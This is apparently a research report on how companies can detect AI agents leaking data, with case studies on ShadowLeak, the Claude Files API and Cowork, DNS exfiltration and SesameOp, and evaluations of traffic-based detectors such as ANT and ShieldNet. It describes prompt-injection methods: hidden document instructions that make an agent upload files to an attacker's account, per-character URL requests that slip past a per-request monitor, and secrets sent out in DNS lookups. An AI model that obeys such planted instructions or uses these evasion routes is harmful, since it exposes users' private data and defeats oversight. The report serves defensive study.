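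With the new method, no single address contained private data, so a monitor on OpenAI's side that checked each request separately could find nothing wrong. But the agent had to make a separate request to the same site for every character, which is an unusual way to read a website, and a monitor that looked at the whole session could notice this. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same full address more than once in a session to make such leaks harder, though not impossible.

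Radware also demonstrated two extensions of the attack. In one, the user gave ChatGPT a file containing instructions, which ChatGPT stored in its long-term memory. From then on, ChatGPT read and obeyed an email from the attacker before answering each message, even in a new chat. In the other, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker, whose server automatically sent the same malicious email to those addresses.

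Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent on January 8 and again stressed that the attack was invisible, saying that no endpoint logs recorded it and no network traffic passed through corporate security tools. This is true of the leak, but the spreading attack would be easier to notice. If many employees received copies of the same email, a mail gateway could detect the pattern without interpreting the instructions. The memory attack would also leave its rules among the user's saved memories. A Radware executive said in the announcement that attackers were already exploiting companies' lack of visibility into agents, but the announcement names no incident.

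OpenAI is not the only provider to have had such gaps in its protections. In 2026, Willison reported in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the design meant to stop Claude's web-fetching tool from leaking data.

### The logs customers can get

Because the theft takes place on the provider's servers, a customer needs the provider's records to investigate it. OpenAI introduced a Compliance API for business customers in July 2024, before Radware reported ShadowLeak in June 2025. OpenAI has since expanded the API, so the current documentation shows what a customer could learn about a similar attack today, not what was available then.

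OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says the records are available only to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Customers can send them to their own DLP tools or to a SIEM, a system that collects security logs and raises alerts. The software company Elastic lists the fields that its connection to the service receives. Three of the logs are relevant here.

| Log | What it could show of an attack like ShadowLeak | What is missing |
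|---|---|---|
| Conversation messages | The employee's request, the finished report, the tools used and the web addresses cited | A field for pages the agent opened but did not cite |
| App activity | The request sent to the mail app and the emails it returned, with the user and conversation | Requests made with the agent's web browser |
| App connections | When the employee connected or disconnected the mail account | What the agent read or did |

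If the app log covered Gmail, a customer could search the returned emails for planted instructions. The customer could then use the shared conversation identifier to find the employee's request and the agent's report. These records would show that the agent had read the attacker's email, and which private messages it had read in the same conversation. They might not show that the agent had sent the data out, because the address of the attacker's page would appear only if the agent cited it.

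That coverage is not guaranteed. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says the available logs depend on the app, product and workspace settings, and tells customers to confirm what they can export for each app. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to download them continuously. New entries become available within minutes, so an alert might arrive while a Deep Research task is still running, but a customer can't rely on it to stop the leak.

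Customers also depend on the provider's logging system working. In February 2026, OpenAI learned from a customer that it was failing to write audit logs for its API, which are separate from the ChatGPT logs described above. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries. A company that receives provider logs can set its own alert for when they unexpectedly stop arriving.

Some agents produce more detailed records. Elastic's field list for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes the arguments and result of each tool call. Manus, another provider of hosted agents, exports separate records for user messages, agent replies, tool calls and tool results, with an identifier that links all the records from one turn. In an attack like ShadowLeak, a trace with full arguments would let the customer see that the agent read the mailbox and then opened the attacker's page, a connection the ChatGPT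 conversation log does not show.

### The controls customers can set

Administrators can choose which apps ChatGPT may use and, for many of them, whether it may only read data or also make changes. They can also require it to ask the user first. These controls would have done little against ShadowLeak while Gmail and web browsing were both enabled, because the agent only needed to read from Gmail and then sent the data out through its browser. An employee who had just asked for a report on their inbox would not have found a request for permission to read it suspicious.

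Restricting the data an agent can read is more useful. For Outlook, administrators can exclude emails with chosen sensitivity labels, so an agent following an injected instruction could not read them through that app. OpenAI documents similar content restrictions for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams, but not for Gmail. These restrictions also depend on someone labelling or organising the data correctly.

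The strictest option is Lockdown Mode, a setting that would have blocked the original attack by turning off Deep Research. It also limits ordinary web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live requests leave the network OpenAI controls, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains. OpenAI's document *Lockdown Mode* warns that planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Data can also still leave through connected apps, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them in managed workspaces. Workspace administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow.

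## Claude's Files API: data sent to an approved destination

A list of approved destinations on OpenAI's side could have stopped ShadowLeak. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, already had such a list when Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found a way to get data out in October 2025. The list included Anthropic's own API, and an attacker can have an Anthropic account.

### Rehberger's finding

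Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it. By default, this sandbox could reach only a short list of domains, most of them for downloading software packages. The first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. All of Anthropic's API customers use that address. The Files API, which is available there, stores an uploaded file in whichever account owns the API key (a secret code that identifies the customer) sent with the request.

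In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document told Claude to save the user's last chat to a file and upload it with the attacker's API key. The file then appeared in the attacker's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and the attacker could ask for several. Claude refused many versions of the attack before Rehberger found one that it would follow. An API key in the document seemed especially likely to trigger a refusal.

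Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. On October 30, it said that this had been a mistake and that such flaws were in scope. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

### The same weakness in Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for general office work that can use files in folders the user selects. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrated the same attack on it. The user connected a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file that appeared to contain instructions for analysing them. The file also contained hidden instructions for Claude to find the largest document and upload it to the attacker's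 account. Cowork never asked the user for approval. The stolen document, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In another test, the stronger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route after reading a software guide that contained malicious instructions. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model.

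Anthropic had warned users at Cowork's release to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor, quoting Willison, objected that it was unfair to expect this of non-programmers. Anthropic then acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

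Cowork ran Claude's code on the user's laptop in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. *How we contain Claude across products* describes the eventual fix, a proxy inside the VM that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that VM, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. Anthropic could not easily make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other API customer. The company now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function available there.

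### Whose network carries the upload

The two demonstrations used the same API but different networks, because the products run code in different places.

| Product | Where Claude's code runs | Network that carries the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai code sandbox | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's |
| Cowork, local session | A VM on the user's computer | The user's or employer's |
| Cowork, cloud session | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's |
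| Claude Code, run locally | The developer's computer | The developer's or employer's |

Rehberger's upload therefore never touched the victim's network, as in ShadowLeak. PromptArmor's did, and an employer could have recorded it.

Cowork has since moved mostly to the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that new tasks on its individual paid plans have run only on Anthropic's servers since October 6, 2026. If a task needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app sends a copy. A network monitor can record this transfer, but the transfer is a normal part of the task, and any theft would happen later on Anthropic's servers.

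Cloud sessions have their own outbound proxy, which allows only listed destinations. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* does not mention an account check, so it is unclear whether this proxy would reject an API key from someone else's account. The risk is lower for Enterprise customers, because their cloud sessions have no network access by default.

The claude.ai sandbox still has network access by default on individual plans. Anthropic's account of the Cowork fix does not mention a matching change to this sandbox. *Create and edit files with Claude* still warns that planted instructions could make Claude leak data through it. Turning off network access closes this route, but data could still leave through external tools the user has connected with MCP.

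### Two uploads to the same domain

Suppose a company's agent runs on an office laptop and uses the Files API to upload a 5 MB contract to the company's Anthropic account. Later, the agent reads a document with planted instructions and uploads the same contract to a stranger's Anthropic account. The table compares the evidence from the two uploads.

| Evidence | Company's account | Stranger's account | Tool that reads it |
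|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | api.anthropic.com | The same | Domain filter, DNS log |
| Data sent | About 5 MB | The same | Flow records |
| Program that connected | The agent | The same | Host telemetry |
| Function requested | File upload | The same | TLS inspection |
| File content | The contract | The same | TLS inspection with DLP |
| API key | The company's | The stranger's | TLS inspection; tool-call monitoring, if it records arguments |
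| Owner of the key | The company | The stranger | Anthropic's account check |
| Where the agent got the key | Its own settings | An outsider's document | Tool-call monitoring with the full trace |

The domain filter would allow both uploads. A flow monitor might raise an alert if the agent rarely sends that much data, but it would be equally likely to do so for either upload. DLP can read the contract but can't separate the two uploads either, because a rule that blocks the contract would also stop the legitimate upload.

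Only the last three rows differ. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the API key, but it cannot match the key to an account unless the company has given it a list of the company's own keys. Anthropic can, because it has to identify the account before accepting the file.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a check that combines the two. A company's proxy decrypts each request to Anthropic and adds a header (a line of extra information) listing the accounts the company allows. Anthropic then checks whether the account behind the key is on the list. In the example, it would accept the first upload and reject the second with an error that names the restriction. The proxy could log that error, so the check could also alert the security team to an attempted theft. But an employee trying to use a personal account would cause the same error,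 so someone would still need to find out what had made the request.

The check only works on traffic that passes through the company's proxy, so it can't cover uploads from Anthropic's cloud. A local VM could also be a problem because it has its own filesystem and may not trust the certificate that the company installed on the laptop. In that case, the connection would fail or the company would have to exempt it from decryption.

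### What the agent's own records show

Tool-call monitoring could distinguish the two uploads without decrypting anything if it records the arguments. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user who expanded the command in Cowork's window could read the whole request, including the attacker's key. Anthropic argues that once planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call and contains no signal to find afterwards. This is true of a log that records only the tool's name and result, but a log of the full command would contain the unfamiliar key.

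Companies can export Cowork's records in the OpenTelemetry format. Niemi, writing for Elastic, lists five types of event, including user prompts and tool call results, each recorded with the user's email address and organisation. That organisation is the employee's own, so the field would be the same for both uploads and would not identify the account that received the file.

The more useful fields, such as file paths and command arguments, are optional. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, an administrator can include them in the export by turning on content capture for sessions started in the desktop app. Sessions started on the web or a phone export only metadata. Command arguments can contain passwords and keys, so the company has to protect the log.

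If the monitor can see command arguments, a simple rule could flag any Cowork command that supplies its own Anthropic API key, since Cowork already has a session token. The rule would work less well for programmers who build products on Claude, because they use such keys every day. For them, the monitor would need to compare each key with the company's own, or detect that the key first appeared in a document from outside.

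Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which monitor the programs and files on a computer, cannot fill this gap. They can detect that Cowork's VM is running but not what happens inside it, because Anthropic built the VM to isolate Claude from the rest of the laptop, and that isolation also blocks security software.

*Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security teams can now use products from companies such as Netskope and Zscaler to check every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it. One configuration covers all Claude products, so it could help with cloud sessions that don't pass through a company's own proxy. The inspecting product would still have to detect a planted instruction or a key belonging to someone outside the company.

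### Other approved domains

A domain allowlist is still useful against simpler thefts. In a February 2026 test of Anthropic's staff, a researcher at the company used a phishing email to persuade an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says there was nothing unusual for a classifier to catch, because the request came from the user. Blocking unapproved destinations would have stopped the transfer regardless of what the prompt said.

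The Files API is one of many approved services that accept data from strangers. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) notes that anyone can publish a package on npm or a file on GitHub, two services that programmers' agents often need. Google's document domain also hosts forms that an attacker can create to collect data. A rule that allows every address under a cloud provider's domain is even weaker, since the attacker can rent one of those addresses. An account check at Anthropic does not prevent any of these. PromptArmor recommends approving exact addresses instead of whole groups of addresses, and checking whether an outsider could supply the account that receives the data at each service.

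### SesameOp: commands hidden in OpenAI's API

Intruders have also used an AI provider's address to disguise ordinary malware. In November 2025, Microsoft described SesameOp, a backdoor (a hidden program that gives an intruder control of a computer) that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API without using a language model. The intruders left encrypted commands as messages in an OpenAI account. The backdoor collected and ran them on the victim's computer, then posted the encrypted results to the same account.

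On the network, this looked like a program using OpenAI, which is routine in many companies. TLS inspection would have exposed the requests and the API key, but not the commands, because the intruders had encrypted those separately.

Microsoft's incident response team found the backdoor in July 2025 through evidence on the victim's computers, where the intruders had been for several months. The team traced a set of web shells, which are scripts that run an intruder's commands on a server, to Microsoft Visual Studio programming tools that had loaded malicious libraries. It then searched for other Visual Studio tools with unusual libraries and found more suspicious files, one of which was SesameOp. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the account and its key.

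To help others find similar activity, Microsoft published a search that lists every program connecting to api.openai.com, with the number of connections, devices and days. An analyst can skip browsers and approved applications and investigate any program with no obvious reason to contact OpenAI. Microsoft also advises companies to review firewall and web server logs often, and to restrict access to unauthorised services at the firewall and proxy.

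The search relies on host telemetry and suits SesameOp, where the program was out of place. It would not distinguish between the two uploads in the example above, because both came from the same legitimate agent.

An account check might have worked against SesameOp, since the backdoor contained a key to the intruders' own account. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* lists a ChatGPT header similar to Anthropic's, but that header identifies a ChatGPT workspace. SesameOp used a key for OpenAI's developer API, so it is unclear whether the restriction would have applied.

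### Claude Code: data in domain lookups

An earlier flaw in Claude Code left much clearer evidence on the network. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and, in early 2025, asked permission before running most commands. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger reports that the tool ran some commands without asking, including several that look up domain names. Text planted in a source file could make Claude read a secret, such as an API key, and look up a domain name that began with the secret and ended with the attacker's domain. The lookup eventually reached the attacker's DNS server, which recorded the full name.

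Rehberger reported the flaw, now CVE-2025-55284, on May 26, 2025, and suggested that Claude Code ask for approval before running those commands. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity and reported it fixed on June 6.

A company that logs its DNS traffic would have had the stolen key in its records, without decrypting any web traffic or knowing anything about the agent. The name in the lookup would also look odd, with a long string of random characters in front of an unfamiliar domain. Security teams already search for such names because ordinary malware uses the same method. Some legitimate services also generate long, random-looking names, so a rule based on appearance alone will produce false alarms. The log also won't include lookups that the laptop sends to an outside DNS provider instead of the company's server.

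## The ANT experiment: judging agents from encrypted traffic alone

The Claude Code flaw put the stolen key in the company's DNS log, where an analyst could read it. But most agent traffic is encrypted, so network teams can usually see only its metadata. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this metadata reveals about what an agent is doing and whether its task is malicious.

ANT (Agent Network Traffic) is a dataset of 3,114 agent runs, published in October 2026 by researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

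### How the researchers matched traffic to actions

The runs used three coding agents that work on the user's own computer: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code ran with three models, which made five configurations in all. Across five scenarios, the researchers gave the agents 20 kinds of task, mostly from public tests of AI ability.

| Scenario | Runs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | 516 | Fixing bugs, reviewing code, completing programs, analysing data |
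| General questions | 1,014 | Six sets of questions, most of which need web searches |
| Scientific evidence | 853 | Five sets of tasks that involve finding papers and checking claims |
| Operating applications | 315 | Using websites; handling contacts, calendar and email in a simulated office |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | Writing attack code, trying to escape a restricted sandbox, attacking a vulnerable website |

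Each run had its own virtual network, so its traffic could not mix with traffic from other runs. The researchers recorded every packet, and the agent's session log recorded each model call and tool call with a timestamp.

They then used the log to divide the traffic into actions. If the log shows a web search starting at 10:00:05 and a page download at 10:00:20, packets that arrive between those times belong to the search, and later ones belong to the download, even if they travel over a connection that the search opened. A language model read the log and named the action in each segment. It produced 3,295 different names, which the researchers sorted into 47 groups such as "search", "code creation" and "SQL injection" (an attack that slips database commands into a website's input).

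Some actions do look different on the network. When Claude Code searches the web, the model provider runs the search, so most of the traffic goes to the provider. When it fetches a page, it looks up the site's domain name and downloads the page directly from the site.

The researchers tested 13 existing methods for classifying encrypted traffic. Five of them classify each connection separately and then combine the results into a verdict on the run. The other eight treat all the packets in a run as one sequence. They come from research on website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the site someone is visiting through an encrypted connection. None of the methods had access to the content of the traffic, and the researchers masked the network addresses so that a method could not memorise which servers each task used.

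### Why 90% accuracy means little here

The test for malicious runs used 209 runs held out from training, 189 harmless and 20 malicious. All 13 methods scored above 90% accuracy, but labeling every run harmless would also score 90.4%.

The table shows how some of the methods compare with that program. The counts follow from the rates that Li and colleagues report.

| Method | What it reads | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught (of 20) | Harmless runs flagged (of 189) |
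|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything harmless | Nothing | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | Directions of the first 3,000 packets | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | Four statistics for each connection | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC, NetMamba | Packet headers in each connection | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion, TrafficFormer | Packet features in each connection | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Directions of the first 5,000 packets | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |
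| Tik-Tok | Directions and times of the first 5,000 packets | 98.1% | At least 16 | At most 4 |

FlowLens reached 92.3% accuracy but caught only four of the 20 malicious runs. AWF caught three but also flagged three harmless runs, so its accuracy was no better than that of a program that flags nothing. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

Tik-Tok performed best, with four mistakes in 209 runs. Deep Fingerprinting did almost as well using only packet directions, the same kind of input AWF uses. The traffic therefore contained useful evidence that AWF did not detect, so a poor result from one method does not show that the evidence is missing.

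The test included only 20 malicious runs, so catching 17 of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The false positive rate matters even more in practice. Deep Fingerprinting flagged 2 of 189 harmless runs, or about 1.1%. At these rates, a company with 10,000 agent runs a day, ten of them malicious, would catch eight or nine of the malicious runs and get about 106 false alarms. An analyst would need the agent's logs to check any of these alarms, because the metadata alone doesn't show what the agent was doing.

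### Why attacks on websites were easier to detect

Most methods were much better at detecting attacks on the vulnerable website than the other two malicious tasks. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all the website attacks, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote attack code or tried to escape its sandbox. The best of these four methods caught six runs in total, so the test probably included only about six website attacks.

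An agent that attacks a website scans for pages, tries different inputs and repeats requests, which creates a distinctive traffic pattern even when the requests are encrypted. But an agent that writes attack code exchanges text with its model and saves a file, just as it would when writing ordinary code, and encryption hides the harmful text.

Tik-Tok and three other fingerprinting methods did relatively well on all three tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods may have detected repeated attempts and extra model calls. When an agent tries to get past a restriction, it often fails, asks the model again and changes its approach. This pattern is easier to find in a whole run than in a single connection, which may explain why all five methods that classify connections separately caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

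### What the test counted as malicious

In all three malicious tasks, the agent had a harmful goal from the start. None of the 20 tasks involves an indirect prompt injection, a hijacked agent leaking its user's data, a malicious tool or a poisoned model. The results therefore do not show whether metadata could reveal attacks like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak. A hijacked agent may need only one extra request, which would leave a much weaker trace than a long series of attacks on a website. Metadata also could not distinguish the two uploads in the Files API example.

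The design also makes the malicious runs easier to recognise than they would be in a company. Every run of a task has the same label, and all the tasks appear in both the training and test data. All the website attacks used one practice site, Juice Shop, so a method could score well by learning what an attack on that site looks like. A fairer test of whether the methods recognise attacks in general would be to leave one malicious task out of training and check whether they still detect it, but the study does not report such a test. Even a method that passed it could not distinguish an intruder's agent from one used by the company's own security testers.

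The researchers acknowledge that they collected some of the traffic in controlled local environments, where timing may differ from real use. This limitation matters most for methods that rely on timing, such as Tik-Tok.

### Recognising scenarios and individual actions

The experiment also tested how well the methods could identify which of the five scenarios a run belonged to. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 73%, with NetMamba scoring highest. Always guessing "general questions", the most common scenario, would have scored 34%.

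The methods often confused general questions with scientific evidence. Across all 13 methods, 35% of the scientific runs were labeled as general questions. In both scenarios, the agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and sends a similar share of its traffic to the model provider. The same difficulty would affect a rule that allowed an agent one kind of research but not another, though the difference between researching a medical paper and researching a celebrity may not matter to a company.

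Traffic to the model provider was the most informative. Retraining eight methods on that traffic alone raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and removing only that traffic lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. A network team that can identify the provider's connections may therefore do better by analysing them separately.

Identifying individual actions was harder still. The eight fingerprinting methods assigned 36% to 46% of the test segments to the correct group out of 47. Guessing "search" every time would have scored 25%. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the segments but more than 91% of each method's correct answers. The methods therefore mostly recognised routine actions, rather than the rare ones that a security team often most wants to find.

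Some of these errors may come from the labels, because the boundaries between the groups are not clearly defined. When the researchers repeated the grouping from different starting points, the results agreed only moderately. They scored about 0.51, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

However, the test made the task easier by using the agent's log to mark where each action began. A real network monitor with only the traffic would have to find those boundaries first. A company that has the log can read the action directly from it. Even a log without content, which the RAS-Eval experiment tested, lists separate tool calls instead of a stream of packets.

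### Finding an agent is a different problem

Every run in ANT comes from an agent, so the dataset cannot be used to test how well a method finds agents among ordinary programs. To find them, a company would start with the addresses and domain names that the researchers masked. A connection to a model provider is good evidence that a program uses a language model, but it does not show whether the program is an agent or what it is doing.

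Canale and Soulis tested this first step in their study of unapproved agents. They ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs five times each, and compared their detector, Agent Detector, with three simpler detectors. The table counts a program as detected if the detector flagged it in most of its runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
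|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file name of a known agent | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | A Python or similar program with an encrypted connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | Any program with an encrypted connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | A connection to a known model service, combined with behaviour and settings | 12 | 0 |

The signature detector found nothing because the agents were home-made scripts with no product name. Both behaviour rules flagged a routine software installation as well as the three "behavioural twins". On the researcher's laptop, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program.

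Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, because Canale and Soulis changed two of its rules after seeing its mistakes on some of the same programs, and it found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. In separate tests of hard cases, it missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine.

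Timing was another weakness. Several providers, including OpenAI, share network addresses with unrelated sites, so the detector has to check which domain names the laptop recently looked up. Windows caches OpenAI's domain name for at most a minute, and those of three other providers for up to five. The detector normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that opened one connection and kept using it. A DNS log on the company's network would still contain the lookup, but would not show which program made it. Combining this log with the detector's scans would help detect agents that use known providers.

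Metadata can sometimes identify the particular agent as well. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that observes encrypted traffic between a user and agents running on a provider's servers. It divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each slice, and gives the counts to a neural network. An agent that generates an image, for example, sends some text, pauses and then sends a large burst of data, while a plain conversation produces a steadier flow.

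AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866. It also distinguished five broad kinds of activity with an F1 of 0.924. When the test included agents outside the 50, the median score for identifying agents stayed above 0.80. But real traffic would be less tidy than the test traffic, because the researchers wrote prompts designed to trigger each agent's main function and assumed that a person used only one agent at a time.

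These results could help a company find out which agents its employees use, but not whether one has been hijacked, because a hijacked agent is still the same agent and may keep the same traffic pattern. Detecting a hijack usually requires reading the traffic's content, as the detector in the ShieldNet experiment did with decrypted traffic.

### The privacy cost

Zhang, Deng and colleagues present AgentPrint as a warning about surveillance. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can observe the same packets as a company's security team. Without decrypting anything, an eavesdropper could learn that someone often uses a medical diagnosis agent, which might mean the person is a doctor or is ill.

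The researchers tested whether a person's choice of agents reveals their occupation. They grouped occupations into 12 categories and let the system make three guesses for each person. For 49 real participants, the right category was among the three guesses 69% of the time. If the categories were equally common, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Encrypted traffic can reveal a conversation's topic even when the model uses no tools. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied 28 language models that send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but largely preserves their length, so the packet sizes depend on the answer. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each one 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering conversations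 from packet sizes and timing.

For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% in precision averaged over all levels of recall, where random guessing would score about 50%. McDonald and Bar Or projected, also for 17 models, that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is fragile. Suppose an eavesdropper watches a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering, and finds five of the 100. A single false alarm among the 11,716 unrelated questions would correspond to about 85 in a million, so precision would fall from 100% to about 6%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The evidence that topics leak is much stronger than the evidence that mass surveillance would produce no false alarms.

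Providers can reduce the leak by adding random padding to each packet, sending several words together or inserting fake packets. In tests on a model that was especially hard to protect, each method lowered the classifier's score by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. Grouping words worked much better for most other models. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. The researchers collected their data before then, so the results do not show how much those services leak now.

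Li and colleagues acknowledge that ANT could also help attackers infer what people do with their agents. Padding and fake packets defend against this, but they also hide patterns that a security team might use. Some providers are already trying to stop traffic from revealing these patterns, so a company that relies on them to supervise its agents may lose that information. The company can still collect host telemetry and application logs from its own machines, while an eavesdropper has only the traffic.

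## ShieldNet: finding malicious tools through their network traffic

ShieldNet, a detector that researchers released in April 2026, decrypts the traffic, whereas the ANT classifiers had only metadata. It also looks for a different threat, malicious tools, which do the job an agent gives them but also run harmful code.

### Why the agent's records look normal

Suppose a company installs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, because one of its tools gives the local time in any city. The agent reads an accurate description of the time lookup, asks for the time in Kolkata and gets the right answer. Meanwhile, the tool's code copies the configuration of a device on the company's network.

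Unlike a prompt injection attacker, the author of a malicious tool doesn't have to get text into the model's context, because the harmful part is in code that the model never reads. Prompt inspection and tool-call monitoring can't detect it, since the request, arguments and result are the same as those of a harmless tool.

The code usually runs on the user's computer with the agent's permissions. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 harmful things a tool could do there. Four need a network connection: sending out the agent's inputs, sending out files, using stolen credentials on outside services, and downloading programs. Most of the others, such as deleting or encrypting files, can happen without any traffic, so only monitoring on the host could record them. In the study, commercial language models wrote working malicious tools at an average cost of one to three cents each.

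### How the researchers built the benchmark

ShieldNet introduces SC-Inject-Bench, a set of more than 10,000 malicious tools for testing detectors. A coding agent made them from 984 tools on 109 MCP servers by inserting scripts into the tools' code. The tools' descriptions, inputs and outputs stayed the same. Each script carries out one of 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The techniques include searching the internal network for other machines, copying files from shared drives and uploading data to cloud storage.

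The researchers then ran the tools in an agent, using requests that suited each tool's advertised purpose, and recorded the traffic. Each malicious script also sent a marker, a harmless signal such as a ping, to confirm that it had run. The researchers kept a malicious run only if the agent had called the tool and the marker appeared in the traffic.

### How ShieldNet works

ShieldNet processes the traffic in five steps:

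1. It records the packets that the agent and its tools send and receive.
2. A proxy decrypts the web traffic, as in ordinary TLS inspection.
3. A program converts the packets into a list of readable events, such as a web request with its content or a query to a network device.
4. A small language model reads the list and names the attack technique or answers "benign". This model, Qwen3-0.6B, has about 600 million parameters, and the researchers trained it further on about 6,000 examples.
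5. In live use, the model makes a new prediction after every 50 packets, using a sliding window of 100 events, so an alarm can come while the tool is still running.

The time request above comes from a sample trace that the researchers published. The user asks for the time in Kolkata, and the model calls the time tool. Before the answer comes back, the tool's machine sends dozens of requests to an internal device using SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. GPT-4.1 classified the run as harmless on the grounds that the user had asked for the time and received it. ShieldNet correctly identified an attempt to copy the device's configuration.

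Detecting this example would not require a language model, or even decryption. A tool that tells the time has no reason to use SNMP, so a firewall rule listing the connections each tool may make would have blocked that traffic. But the sensor has to be in the right place, because if the tool and the device are on the same part of the office network, their traffic may never reach the firewall at the edge of the company's network.

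### Results

The table gives results for individual traffic captures. The recall figures are estimates, calculated from the other two columns by assuming that about 95% of the captures were malicious.

| Detector | What it reads | F1 | False positive rate | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | Decrypted event list | 0.995 | 0.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-0.6B without the extra training | Network traffic | 0.774 | 84.7% | 66% |
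| GPT-4.1 | Network traffic | 0.854 | 17.3% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | Network traffic | 0.757 | 12.6% | 61% |
| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 0.974 | 100% | 100% |
| Suricata | Network traffic | 0.062 | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tool inputs and outputs | 0.023 | 1.1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 0.011 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The two monitors that read only tool inputs and outputs flagged malicious and harmless captures about equally often, so an alarm was no evidence that a capture was malicious. A better model would not have helped, because the researchers had left the inputs and outputs unchanged. The test confirms that these monitors can't detect this kind of attack, but it did not measure how well they detect tools that return planted instructions or false answers.

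Suricata, a widely used signature-based intrusion detection system, raised no false alarms but caught only about 3% of the attacks. Safe-NID, which learns what normal traffic looks like, flagged everything.

The researchers also scored whole tools, counting a tool as flagged if any of its captures was flagged. ShieldNet's F1 rose to 0.998, but its false positive rate rose to 2.2%. The F1 scores of both monitors of inputs and outputs stayed below 0.06.

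ShieldNet depends heavily on decryption. Without it, ShieldNet flagged 89.6% of harmless tools, often misclassifying ordinary encrypted agent traffic as data theft. If the model was trained only on decrypted traffic, some of the increase in false alarms would come from unfamiliar input rather than from evidence hidden by encryption. A detector trained on encrypted traffic might do better, as some methods in the ANT experiment did.

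Even then, ShieldNet's F1 was 0.977. A detector that would be useless in practice scored almost as well as a good one, which is a reason to distrust F1 in this experiment.

### What ShieldNet may have learned

The benchmark includes only techniques that are visible on the network. That is reasonable for testing a network detector, but the 99% recall applies only to those attacks, not to malicious tools in general. ShieldNet's developers acknowledge that it can't detect purely local actions, such as deleting a file or changing its permissions.

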